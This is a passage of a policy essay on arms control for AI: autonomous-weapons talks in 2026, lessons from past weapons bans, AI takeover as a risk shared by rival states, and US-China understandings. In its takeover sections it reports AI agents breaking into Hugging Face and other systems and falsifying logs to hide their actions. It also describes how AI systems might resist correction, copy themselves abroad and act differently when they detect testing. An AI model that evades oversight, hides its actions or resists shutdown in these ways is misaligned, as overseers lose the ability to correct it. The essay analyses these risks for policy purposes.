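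The chair also explained that the group's description does not cover a weapon that officers send against a particular formation of tanks, but does cover one they send to attack any tank it finds in a valley. Both weapons choose which tank to hit, and an enemy watching the attack could hardly tell which order the officers gave.

Governments accepted broad wording partly because no duty yet depends on it. Turkey, which makes armed drones, said it understood the description as "without prejudice to future understandings" and that the text did not require constant human control. It also said that "must" in the text only restated each country's existing duties, and that the group's work should not lead to a binding treaty. If a ban ever depends on the description, governments that want to keep their drones will probably reopen it.

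States have banned a weapon before while exempting some versions of it. The 2008 treaty against cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over an area, forbids their use under any circumstances. Scharre and Lamberth point out that the treaty's definition exempts several kinds, and that Australia made sure it left out an artillery shell the country already owned. They think this helped the treaty, since states could agree on exceptions in the definition while the public heard a simple ban.

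### The conference of November 2026

The members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons review it every five years. At the previous review, in 2021, a majority wanted to open negotiations on autonomous weapons. Decisions require consensus, however, and Human Rights Watch held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for blocking the negotiations. Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* reported that the United States and Russia argued at the time for a code of conduct.

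Before the Seventh Review Conference, the expert group spent 30 days in formal meetings over three years on a list of elements for a possible agreement. It adopted the list by consensus on 4 September 2026. Under the agreed elements, the law of war applies, armies need "control and human judgment" to comply with it, and people must be able to understand a weapon's likely effects. Austria complained that a few delegations had made last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had disappeared. RBC-Ukraine reports that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the text in Geneva and removed a requirement that a person check targets chosen by AI before a strike. The two armies did not want that requirement to slow their attacks.

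Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference start negotiating a treaty and finish within a year. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch rejected the five years that Washington had suggested, noting that governments have completed treaties in 15 months.

Russia stopped the conference on its first morning, 16 November, by objecting to the participation of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups. Without agreement on who could speak, members could not adopt an agenda. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reports that Russia accused the EU of politicising the talks, while campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its weapons in Ukraine.

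Russia had used the same objection in 2024 to force members to hold their whole annual meeting informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). The following year Australia submitted a protest on behalf of itself and 49 other countries (Australia, 2025). Such disputes use up time, and a state that wants no decision can get its way by letting the week run out. Diplomats told *The Guardian* that the Russians were stalling deliberately, whereas the American delegation was looking for a statement that everyone could accept. The dispute also kept the conference from its main task, reviewing how well members obey the existing rules on mines and incendiary weapons. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, regretted this given the number of wars under way, according to Anews.

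Under the compromise, reached early on Saturday, 21 November, the expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument and then recommend its legal form. The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, said that members would write the text before deciding whether it should be binding, non-binding or a mixture, according to Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*.

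This goes a little further than the group's previous task, which was to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument. The group must now produce the instrument itself. Nakamitsu and Thöni called that a significant achievement. In WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, objected that states had agreed to talk for a fourteenth year while the weapons were already in use.

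Writing the text first has some advantages. Armies could learn from a precise text where the limits lie, even if it had no legal force, and governments might find it easier to bind themselves to words they already know. But this order gives reluctant states two chances to object. They can weaken the draft in case it becomes binding, and in 2028 any one of them can still refuse to make it binding. Turkey's reservations about the word "must" suggest that the weakening of the draft has already begun.

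### Why some weapons bans held

Scharre and Lamberth examined attempts to control weapons from ancient India to the present. They found that states want a ban when a weapon seems horrible and not especially useful, and that usefulness matters more. A ban is more likely to last if the line is clear, if armies can obey it in battle, if each side can see whether the other is obeying, and if only a few states have to agree. They also concluded that an agreement's legal status "seems to have little to no bearing on its success". States broke binding treaties in both world wars and have kept some unwritten promises.

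| Ban | What it ruled out | What armies gave up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding bullets, 1899 | Bullets that flatten in the body | Some power to stop an enemy soldier | Armies have largely kept to it |
| Gas shells, 1899 | Projectiles that spread poison gas | A weapon nobody had tested in battle | Germany used gas in 1915 |
| Bombs from balloons, 1899 and 1907 | Dropping projectiles from balloons | A weapon of uncertain value | Germany bombed Liège from an airship in 1914 |
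| Submarine rules, 1930 and 1936 | Sinking merchant ships without warning or care for the crew | The submarine's main advantage, surprise | Collapsed early in the Second World War |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Lasers designed to blind permanently | Little, since lasers that dazzle remain lawful | No army has fielded them |

The three bans adopted at The Hague in 1899 fared differently. The gas ban covered only gas in projectiles, so when German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine by hand at Ypres in April 1915, their government argued that this was legal. Europe's armies then made gas a routine weapon, but learned that it killed relatively few soldiers who had masks and seldom changed the outcome of a battle. In the Second World War the major powers all had large stocks, but none used gas on the battlefield against an enemy able to retaliate with gas. Everyone could understand a rule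 against all gas and see if an enemy broke it.

Governments wrote rules that required a submarine to surface, warn a merchant ship and see to the safety of its crew before sinking it. Submarines could not obey these rules in practice, because they were easy to ram or shoot on the surface and had no room for survivors. Britain also armed its merchant ships and told them to ram submarines. Germany ordered its submarines to follow the rules in 1939 but dropped the order within weeks. Hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan.

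The ban on blinding lasers required states to give up almost nothing, because it was narrow and came before any army depended on the weapon. It defined the banned weapons by what they were designed to do, so new technology did not make it obsolete.

Autonomous weapons resemble submarines more than blinding lasers. A rule that a person must approve each strike would stop the weapons from fighting when their communications are jammed, much as requiring submarines to surface before attacking took away surprise. A losing army would be under heavy pressure to break the rule. The other side might not notice, because a drone with an operator looks the same as one without, and its software can change overnight. Fear of reprisal kept gas off the battlefield in the Second World War, but a state can't respond in kind to a violation it can't detect.

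The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people most resembles the agreements that succeeded. "No machines that hunt people" is almost as simple a rule as "no gas", and many people find the idea of such machines repellent. Armies could keep their missile defences and the drones they use to destroy tanks and radars. But small drones that kill soldiers have become one of the main weapons in Ukraine, so armies would give up far more under this ban than they did under the laser ban. There is also little time left to act before armies depend on autonomous versions of these drones. Activists say that drones able to choose their own targets have appeared in some conflicts but that armies have not yet deployed them widely.

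Scharre and Lamberth suggested in 2022 that states base limits on features their rivals can observe. If states worried about swarms of small drones that kill people, they could ban all small armed drones, whether or not a person flies them. Cold War treaties banned whole classes of missile because an inspector could not easily tell which ones carried nuclear warheads. But after years of drone warfare in Ukraine, hardly any army would give up all its small armed drones.

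Their other suggestion is more promising. States could agree on how armed autonomous ships should behave near one another, including how they signal before using force. No state would have to give up a weapon, and each navy could observe whether the other's ships followed the rules. In Stein's terms, this is closer to coordination than to collaboration, since neither navy gains from an accidental battle. The rules would also directly address the danger of escalation, and the few states with such ships could agree on them without the other members of the Convention. A navy could still suddenly change its ships' software to break the rules in wartime, but the rules would matter most in a crisis before a war, when both sides still wanted to avoid one.

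The bombing of 1940 shows how much one mistake can affect such a crisis. Hitler had ordered that only he could authorize terror bombing of British cities, and Britain officially aimed at military targets, although its bombs often missed them. On 24 August, several German crews got lost at night and bombed central London. Britain bombed Berlin in response, and Hitler launched the Blitz, with each government believing it was retaliating against the other.

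### A treaty without the main producers

The countries that want a treaty could write one outside the Convention, and In den Bosch warned in March 2026 that some might do so if its members failed to agree (Al-Monitor, 2026). Stop Killer Robots has named the General Assembly as a possible place to start, since it decides by vote and no country has a veto. Russia, which would lose its veto there, calls any other forum counterproductive.

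Campaigners' favorite precedent is the landmine treaty. In 1995, when mines lay in 68 countries and were killing thousands of civilians a year, members of the Convention met to discuss them, and only 14 states supported a ban. The following year the members adopted rules that still allowed anti-personnel mines. Frustrated governments and campaign groups went outside the Convention. Seventy-five states met in Ottawa in October 1996, Canada challenged them to finish a treaty within a year, and 122 states signed it in 1997. By 2022 the treaty had 164 members, and states had destroyed or removed more than 53 million mines.

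The United States, Russia and China never joined the Ottawa treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines. The treaty still influenced the United States, which promised in 2014 not to use such mines outside the Korean peninsula. It did not restrain Russia, whose troops laid at least seven types of them in Ukraine in the first months of the 2022 invasion.

Autonomous weapons are harder to ban than landmines. Britain, France and Germany signed the landmine treaty, but all three now prefer a non-binding text on autonomous weapons. Mines had injured and killed civilians for decades and many armies could do without them, whereas autonomous weapons are new and armies are still discovering what they can do. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argues that a ban can hardly count as a success if the countries that make or use the weapon do not ratify it, even if most others do. A treaty without the United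 States, Russia, Israel and the main European powers would probably fall short by that standard. It could still help by setting a clear definition and making the weapons look shameful, which might affect what companies sell and what voters tolerate.

The landmine treaty has also lost members. Several European countries, including Finland, Poland and the Baltic states, have left it because they fear a Russian invasion and want mines to defend their borders. They had given up a useful weapon that Russia kept, and changed their minds when Russia became more dangerous. If Russia refused to join a treaty on autonomous weapons, its members would be in the same position from the start.

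## AI takeover, a harm with no winner

A country that gives up landmines may find that its neighbour has kept them. No country can keep an AI takeover in reserve as a weapon, because nobody would control the AI system. Rendall and colleagues conclude that the United States and China both have a vital interest in avoiding a race to superintelligence.

Proponents argue that rival states all want to avoid AI takeover because an AI system that escapes control can spread across borders and harms its makers along with everyone else. They add that no government wants to lose power to a machine, and that autocrats want it least because they allow no rivals at home. On this view, each government gains if its rival's AI systems are safe. Each of these claims is open to objection. Sceptics also doubt the whole argument, either because they think the danger is remote or because they suspect that those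 who warn of it want to slow someone else's AI development.

### An escaped system harms its maker

Developers reward an AI system in training for doing what they want, but they mostly can't tell why it does it. A system with the wrong aims may behave well until people put it to use. Whatever its aims, it could pursue them better with more money and computing power, and hardly at all if someone switched it off, so it would have reason to resist correction. It could harm people, including its own makers, without being hostile to them. Rendall and colleagues quote the physicist Stephen Hawking, who pointed out that someone in charge of a hydroelectric project may flood an anthill without hating ants.

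Some people accept that an AI takeover has no winner but still want their country to build superintelligence first, because they expect to keep control of it, in which case the race might have a winner. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should get well ahead so that it could use part of its lead to work on safety at the critical moment. Anthropic also holds that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment". Three American writers on AI strategy, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, warn of a harsher view, similar to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", in which officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind.

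Rendall and colleagues answer that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes too much. China would have to refrain from attacking before the Americans succeeded, and then either accept American terms or lose a conflict that did no more harm than Washington could bear. Washington would also have to want to use its lead for safety. President Trump told reporters in September 2026 that the United States was ahead by "at least a year" and would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If a president who believes he has such a lead won't use any of it for safety, the case for getting the lead first is much weaker.

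### It can cross borders

A superintelligent system could copy itself over the internet, as computer viruses already do. Far less capable systems crossed borders without permission in 2026. In a break-in that OpenAI disclosed in July, nearly 700 agents built with its models got into Hugging Face's platform during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they were doing. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Anthropic's Claude had also attacked outside organisations during testing.

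The incident did little damage but had considerable political consequences. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. He predicted that otherwise a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, said they agreed. The American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about such incidents.

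These cases are good evidence that an accident at an American company can reach other countries, whose governments have no say in how the company runs its tests. They are much weaker evidence that a takeover is close, because nobody has reported an agent that its makers could not stop. The falsified logs are the most worrying detail, since people can't correct a system if they don't know what it is doing.

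A state might try to shut out an escaped AI system. China already filters its internet traffic with the rest of the world, but foreign hackers still get through. A more serious problem is that some government might be willing to take the system in. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor, who imagines an AI system sending copies of its code, with engineering instructions, to governments that have little to lose, and promising to help them dominate the world. North Korea, for example, might see an American company's loss of control as a stroke of luck. It would probably regret the deal, but perhaps too late to prevent harm to everyone else.

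### Autocrats have the most to lose, and perhaps to gain

The Chinese Communist Party doesn't tolerate organisations it can't control, and an AI system that nobody could switch off would be one. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September 2026 that AI could threaten China's "political, institutional, and ideological security". But he was warning about human enemies. He described AI in the hands of "hostile forces and individuals with ulterior motives", and foreign organisations that could use it to find weaknesses in Chinese networks, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). The threat of AI controlled by others gives China a reason to build more AI at home.

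Rulers who fear losing power also have more reason to want a superintelligence that obeys them. Aschenbrenner feared that such a system could make totalitarian rule permanent because it would be so good at coercion and manipulation. Rendall and colleagues think this fear is reasonable and add that an American monopoly could help a would-be dictator in the United States. An autocrat may therefore want the technology more than an elected president does if he believes his engineers can keep control of it, but he has more reason than anyone to stop if he doubts them.

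### When a rival's failure is welcome

Rendall and colleagues write that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of a superintelligence. This seems right, but most failures will be smaller. If Chinese AI agents kept deleting their customers' files, American companies would win those customers. If the Chinese army couldn't trust its AI systems to follow orders, the Pentagon would be relieved. Each government wants the other's systems to avoid catastrophic failures but may be happy to see them fail in ordinary ways. The trouble is that the same research may prevent both kinds of failure.

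### Is the danger too remote?

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's essay, Trump wrote that AI taking over the world "is a HOAX", according to NDTV's *SICK Conspiracy*. He added that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. He sounded a little less certain that day when he told a technology conference by phone, "We have to be a little bit careful," though not to the point of stopping an industry (CBN's *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'*).

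Some Chinese specialists make a milder version of the same objection. *AI Safety in China #24*, from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, summarises a report by a major think tank affiliated with the Chinese state. The think tank accepts that very advanced AI could escape control, but ranks the risk as a medium-to-low priority for government because it considers it unlikely to happen soon. The American political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence if, by assumption, nobody can yet conceive of one. Rendall and colleagues reply that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine but were still dangerous.

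Expert opinion leaves the likelihood of AI takeover uncertain. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40 per cent saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI systems would emerge by 2043. Such systems could fail to gain power, so this is not a forecast of takeover. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence that year, found it hard to be extremely confident either that such systems pose a large threat to human survival or that they pose none. The survey and the review predate the agents of 2026.

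A government that thinks an AI takeover is unlikely may want to avoid one as much as others do, but it won't give up much to prevent it. In the small model, the less worried state sets the pace for both.

### Is the warning a trick?

In his essay, Amodei asked for a worldwide slowdown, which he said would need China's cooperation. He also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, and asked Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry called such talk "fearmongering". *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI and said its apparent concern for global security hid an aim of containing China.

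The Chinese officials' suspicion had a basis in the essay, which did combine the two requests. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American research centre on Asia, asks what cooperation on safety would look like while Washington restricts China's access to advanced compute. New American limits on Chinese access to chips took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

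Some leaders in Washington are suspicious of the campaign for limits on AI. Trump called it a "SICK conspiracy". His AI adviser, David Sacks, questioned whether the companies' motives were "purely altruistic" and told them to slow down on their own if they wanted to. Mike Johnson, the House speaker, said that emergency regulation would make the United States lose the race to China (The Independent News' *Trump dismisses AI safety concerns as 'hoax'*). Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would bankrupt them. He meant this as grounds for suspicion, but executives who ask for rules that would hurt their own companies are at least as likely to be frightened.

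*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on the American blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates that the safety rules that campaigners propose would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent, while the United States starts with about ten times China's compute. Most people who want a complete pause want China to pause too. This is a good answer to Johnson on modest rules such as safety testing, but Amodei was asking for more, and a slowdown that only American companies observed would reduce their lead.

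### What Trump and Xi have said

Members of Congress and AI executives urged Trump to pursue a safety framework during Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. Before the meeting, Trump posted that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", and that China did too. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he wrote, meaning the Justice Department. At the White House on 24 September, Xi said that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control" (Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026)). He said the same in Shenzhen on 19 November.

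American politicians take different positions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who runs the talks with China, has favoured modest voluntary guardrails. In November he said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). In Congress, members of both parties support the AI Kill Switch Act. One of the bill's backers says people must be able to turn off every AI model and agent. Republicans suffered setbacks in the midterm elections that month, but Trump has not announced a change of mind.

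Xi's phrase could cover several fears. According to China's official account of the September talks, reported in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), the two sides can jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI. Misuse involves someone using AI, but nobody is using a system that has escaped control, so the account leaves unclear how far, if at all, Xi was talking about takeover.

### Does Beijing mean it?

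If Trump is right about the American lead in AI, a common limit would help China catch up, so Xi would call for human control whether or not he feared an AI takeover. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese specialist on China, thinks Xi aimed to "keep dragging things out and keep talking" at the 2026 summits (*As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026)). But Kuo was describing the summits in general, and Xi has many other reasons to delay, including trade and Taiwan.

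Better evidence comes from what Chinese institutions do when they are not addressing Americans. In April 2025 the computer scientist Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, on AI. A few months later he warned publicly that people could lose control of AI that improves itself, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that summer's World AI Conference in Shanghai. In February 2026 a think tank under the industry ministry added deception and loss of control to the safety tests it runs on AI models (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*). A Chinese report on AI agents proposes limits on their autonomy and ways for people to intervene. Testing for loss of control costs money, and Americans rarely read Chinese technical documents, so the testing is probably not staged for them.

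Other evidence suggests that China's concern is mild. The report on agents deals mainly with more immediate problems such as leaked data, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Guidelines for AI emergencies from a Chinese standards body mention the most advanced risks only briefly (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*). The safety commitments made by seventeen Chinese companies are voluntary. MacCarthy and Schonander's *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (2026) cites an evaluation that found the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 less reliable than American models at refusing requests for help with biological weapons. That is a risk of misuse rather than takeover, but a government that was very worried about AI would probably have pressed its companies harder on both.

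Three American specialists spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026, making the case about the risk of losing control of AI to researchers, officials and company representatives. They left more hopeful, having found enough agreement for a structured dialogue (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), in *Ahead of Beijing*). But people who attend such meetings are more interested in the subject than most officials are. An unnamed American official also told the *Los Angeles Times* that worry about containing AI was growing within China. His account is harder to dismiss, because his administration has little to gain by saying so.

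The evidence suggests that Chinese leaders sincerely want to keep control of AI and don't expect to lose it soon. Some American officials share that view, while others share Trump's. So far, neither government is prepared to give up much.

### A race that Washington describes

Rendall and colleagues argue that the supposed race to superintelligence is largely an American story. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* similarly describes many American policymakers and think tanks as believing that whoever first reaches something like human-level general AI will win, because it will use the advantage against everyone else. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher quoted by Rendall and colleagues, concludes that "US-associated actors" have constructed and promoted almost all of the narrative that China is in this race. Many of these actors are technology companies, which want government support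 and light regulation. Rendall and colleagues compare them to earlier groups with privileged information and a stake in competition who exaggerated foreign threats.

They also point out that neither country has kept AI as secret as the early nuclear programmes, and that China has not publicly acted as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. The United States has been inconsistent, repeatedly loosening its chip controls and letting Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China under certain conditions.

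The argument is stronger as a criticism of American certainty than as a description of Chinese intentions, because China's public conduct would look the same if it had a secret programme. The Soviet Union hid Biopreparat, its biological weapons programme, for years. Washington has also begun tightening its chip controls again. Chinese officials do speak of rivalry, and Chen's essay called AI "the main battleground for global technological competition". A country can compete hard to sell AI, and to hack with it, without aiming at superintelligence, but an American official who reads Chen's words is unlikely to make that distinction.

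### What evidence could change minds

If the two governments disagree mainly about how likely a takeover is, better evidence should bring them closer. The agents' break-ins were an early test of this. They helped persuade several industry leaders and start talks between the governments, but within weeks Trump was calling takeover a hoax.

Part of the difficulty is that the same incident can convince a government that AI is both more dangerous and more worth having. An engineer may be frightened by hundreds of agents that can break into a company and cover their tracks, but a general may see a useful weapon. Chen wrote about American models that can find vulnerabilities at scale and carry out complex hacking tasks, and treated them as tools in the hands of hostile states.

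Takeover also has no equivalent of a nuclear test, because nothing short of an actual takeover would demonstrate the danger conclusively. Governments have to rely on less conclusive signs, and they will interpret these differently unless they agree beforehand on what would count as alarming. Kelly, a former FBI agent, presented a method for doing this to his Chinese audiences. It is based on how intelligence agencies list warning signs in advance and then watch for them.

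Rival governments also need evidence that does not come only from the other side. Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation, tests models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek, and tracks four risks, one of which is loss of control. The monitoring began partly because developers' own assessments lack common standards and independent checks, according to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. An American official might distrust these results, but American testers can run their own tests on the same models. Rendall and colleagues caution that good results from any tester may be falsely reassuring, because advanced systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their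 behaviour.

Accounts of real incidents avoid that problem because nobody staged them. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel might carry a warning when an AI agent gets into websites in either country without permission. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need to agree on which were serious enough to share. Otherwise each government would hear only rumours of the other's accidents.

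### Giving a rival the lock

In the 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the design for nuclear weapon locks, which made an accidental war less likely without making Soviet weapons more powerful. Rendall and colleagues think the same reasoning applies to methods for keeping AI under control. If one country finds such a method and publishes it, they expect others to adopt it, and publishing it would also signal that the country does not want a race.

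Later attempts to share the locks were less successful. China asked for help with them in the 1990s, and the Clinton administration refused because it feared revealing too much about American warheads. After 2001 American officials also decided against giving the technology to Pakistan, whose officials suspected that the locks might contain a hidden switch for disabling the weapons. A Chinese company could have the same suspicion about an American method for controlling AI. Publishing the method would help, since Chinese engineers could then examine it and test it on their own models.

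A more important difference between AI safety methods and the early locks is that some safety methods also make the systems more capable. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including members of their safety teams, described how to teach an AI system aims that are hard to write down by training it on people's choices between pairs of results. OpenAI later used the technique to turn a program that predicted text into ChatGPT, which became a great commercial success. An AI system that reliably does what its users want is both safer and worth more to a company or an army.

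Even the locks had a small effect of this kind, because a government that trusts its locks can put warheads in more places. The effect is far larger with AI. If American officials gave China a reliable way to make agents follow orders, they would lower the chance of a Chinese accident but also help the Chinese army rely on agents in battle. They might accept that tradeoff if they expected an AI takeover soon. Trump does not expect one, and after the September summit he told reporters that he was "not looking to open it up".

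Some methods are less risky to share. Explaining how a company isolates its models from the internet during tests gives little help to anyone trying to build a stronger model, and the same is true of accounts of past accidents. Tests for dangerous behaviour are nearly as safe to share, although a test for knowledge of biological weapons has to contain some of that knowledge. But a detailed account of how a company monitors its agents would help anyone trying to evade the monitoring. Bessent's plan to exchange practices for testing models is one of the less risky exchanges, and MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts from both governments to start with it. They point out that American and Soviet experts worked together on ways to monitor missiles by satellite and to carry out inspections.

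The United States also had a working lock to give away, whereas nobody has a method that is known to keep a superintelligent system under control. For now, the two countries could exchange only partial remedies and accounts of what has gone wrong. An American company that found a full solution would have to decide whether to publish it without knowing whether its government would object.

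## What governments have agreed about AI since 2023

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for sharing reports of AI accidents. Such reports are among the safer kinds of information a government can give a rival. The agreement is one of a few understandings on AI that both governments have joined since 2023. None is legally binding, and no outside body has the authority to judge whether a government has kept its word. They differ in how precise they are and how much of them is in writing.

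| Understanding | Where the words are | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | One text, endorsed by 28 countries and the EU | Low | Scientists advise governments |
| Human control of nuclear launch decisions, November 2024 | The same pledge in two separate statements | High on who decides, none on anything else | None |
| Talks between governments on AI, May 2026 | A Chinese spokesman's answer at a press briefing | Low | None |
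| Regular dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Two nearly identical texts | Low, since "incident" has no definition | None |
| Humans in military decisions, November 2026 | An American television interview | Low | None |

### Bletchley and Geneva

In November 2023 the British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The governments attending endorsed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", on purpose or by accident. The declaration singles out cybersecurity and biotechnology and also mentions problems of control, so it covers three of the four harms. The summit dealt with civilian AI, not autonomous weapons. The United States, China and Israel endorsed the declaration, but Russia did not take part.

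The governments promised to identify the risks together and to develop their own policies against them. Nobody could prove that a government had broken such a promise. The most useful result was a survey of the science, which grew into the report by Bengio and colleagues. At later summits, governments had trouble reaching even this much agreement. In Seoul in May 2024, China did not sign the ministers' statement. In Paris in February 2025, China signed the summit statement, but the United States and Britain refused.

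Two weeks after Bletchley, Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed that their governments would talk about AI. Fudan University in Shanghai traces the present dialogue to that meeting. When officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. They issued no joint statement and held no second round while Biden was president.

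In Geneva, the American delegation wanted to talk about the dangers of AI, while the Chinese delegation wanted relief from the chip controls, which Washington regarded as a way of dealing with those dangers. Neither had publicly aimed for a specific agreement, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Нельзя доверять интеллекту* (2024). In July 2024 China broke off separate talks on nuclear arms control in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan, and by then the American election was close. Each government was worried mainly about what the other would do with AI, which left them little to work on together.

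### Who decides to launch

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi went further than their officials had and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in BusinessLive's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024). China's foreign ministry published the same pledge. The White House also said the two leaders wanted to develop military AI prudently and responsibly, but the Chinese account, as quoted by Kommersant, does not mention this.

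This pledge is the most precise thing the two governments have agreed about AI, and it required the least of them. No leader wants to give a machine the power to start a nuclear war, so the pledge is close to what Keohane calls harmony. It still showed each government that the other felt the same way, which removed one reason to automate out of fear.

The pledge covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. It would allow a president to make that decision based on a software warning that nobody has time to check. For example, software might combine satellite and radar data and conclude that missiles are on their way, leaving the president ten minutes to respond.

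Russia, which has the world's largest nuclear stockpile, has not joined it. Washington had urged all five of the long-recognised nuclear powers to make the same promise, but Kommersant reports that the war in Ukraine kept talks on this from starting. The subject did not come up again when Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Their joint declaration, printed in full by the Greek outlet Newsbomb, repeats that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, but does not mention AI. The three promised talks on nuclear risks but set no date. Putin told reporters that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

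### Two accounts of the same agreement

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two sides did not announce their AI agreement with the summit's other results. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit covers beef, poultry and 200 Boeing aircraft but does not mention AI. Foreign Minister Wang Yi also left AI out when he listed new exchanges in fields from public health to tourism (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026)). On 19 May a ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said in answer to a question that the leaders had agreed to hold talks between the two governments on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). The American side said one purpose was to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. Fudan University (2026) credits the summit with moving AI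 into a more pragmatic setting.

The talks began on 20 September in New York, when the teams of Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Bessent met about trade. Xinhua's report, carried by China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), mentioned AI in one sentence at the end. After Xi visited Washington that week, each government published a text on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which match almost word for word. Both describe a dialogue to exchange views on "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

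The White House wrote "SI", for "super intelligence", where the Chinese government wrote "AI". It also announced that the two leaders had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese text does not mention this. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a machine far beyond human ability, while Trump uses it for all AI. "SI incidents" would therefore cover nothing that has happened yet in the researchers' sense, but could include a faulty chatbot in the White House's. The texts also differ on the next exchange, which is promised "by" November in the American version and "in" November in the Chinese one.

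US and Chinese officials also want the dialogue to lead to different outcomes. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme of control", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). On 28 September, three days after Xi's visit ended, Guo called the dialogue an important pathway and asked for the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026). A channel between the two governments is compatible with both positions, but the multilateral treaty needed to cover third parties would conflict with the American one.

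### What Bessent said after Shenzhen

On 20 November 2026, the day after Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on the military use of AI. He said humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". He then said that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports all three versions, which describe different commitments.

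If a commander approves an attack in the morning and sends 300 drones into a valley to choose their own targets until nightfall, the operation meets the last version, because a human was involved in launching it. It violates the first version if each choice of target is a military decision. "Major" also needs a definition, because a skirmish between two unmanned boats may seem minor to the officers who launched them and still start a war. Armies that want autonomous weapons can accept the last version but probably not the first.

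No written statement after the 2026 talks included the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's account of the meeting mentions preventing AI risks and keeping the technology under human control, but names no military limits (Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). Bessent, who described the conversation, is a treasury secretary, and neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The two governments' 2024 promise about nuclear weapons was much narrower, but they put it in writing.

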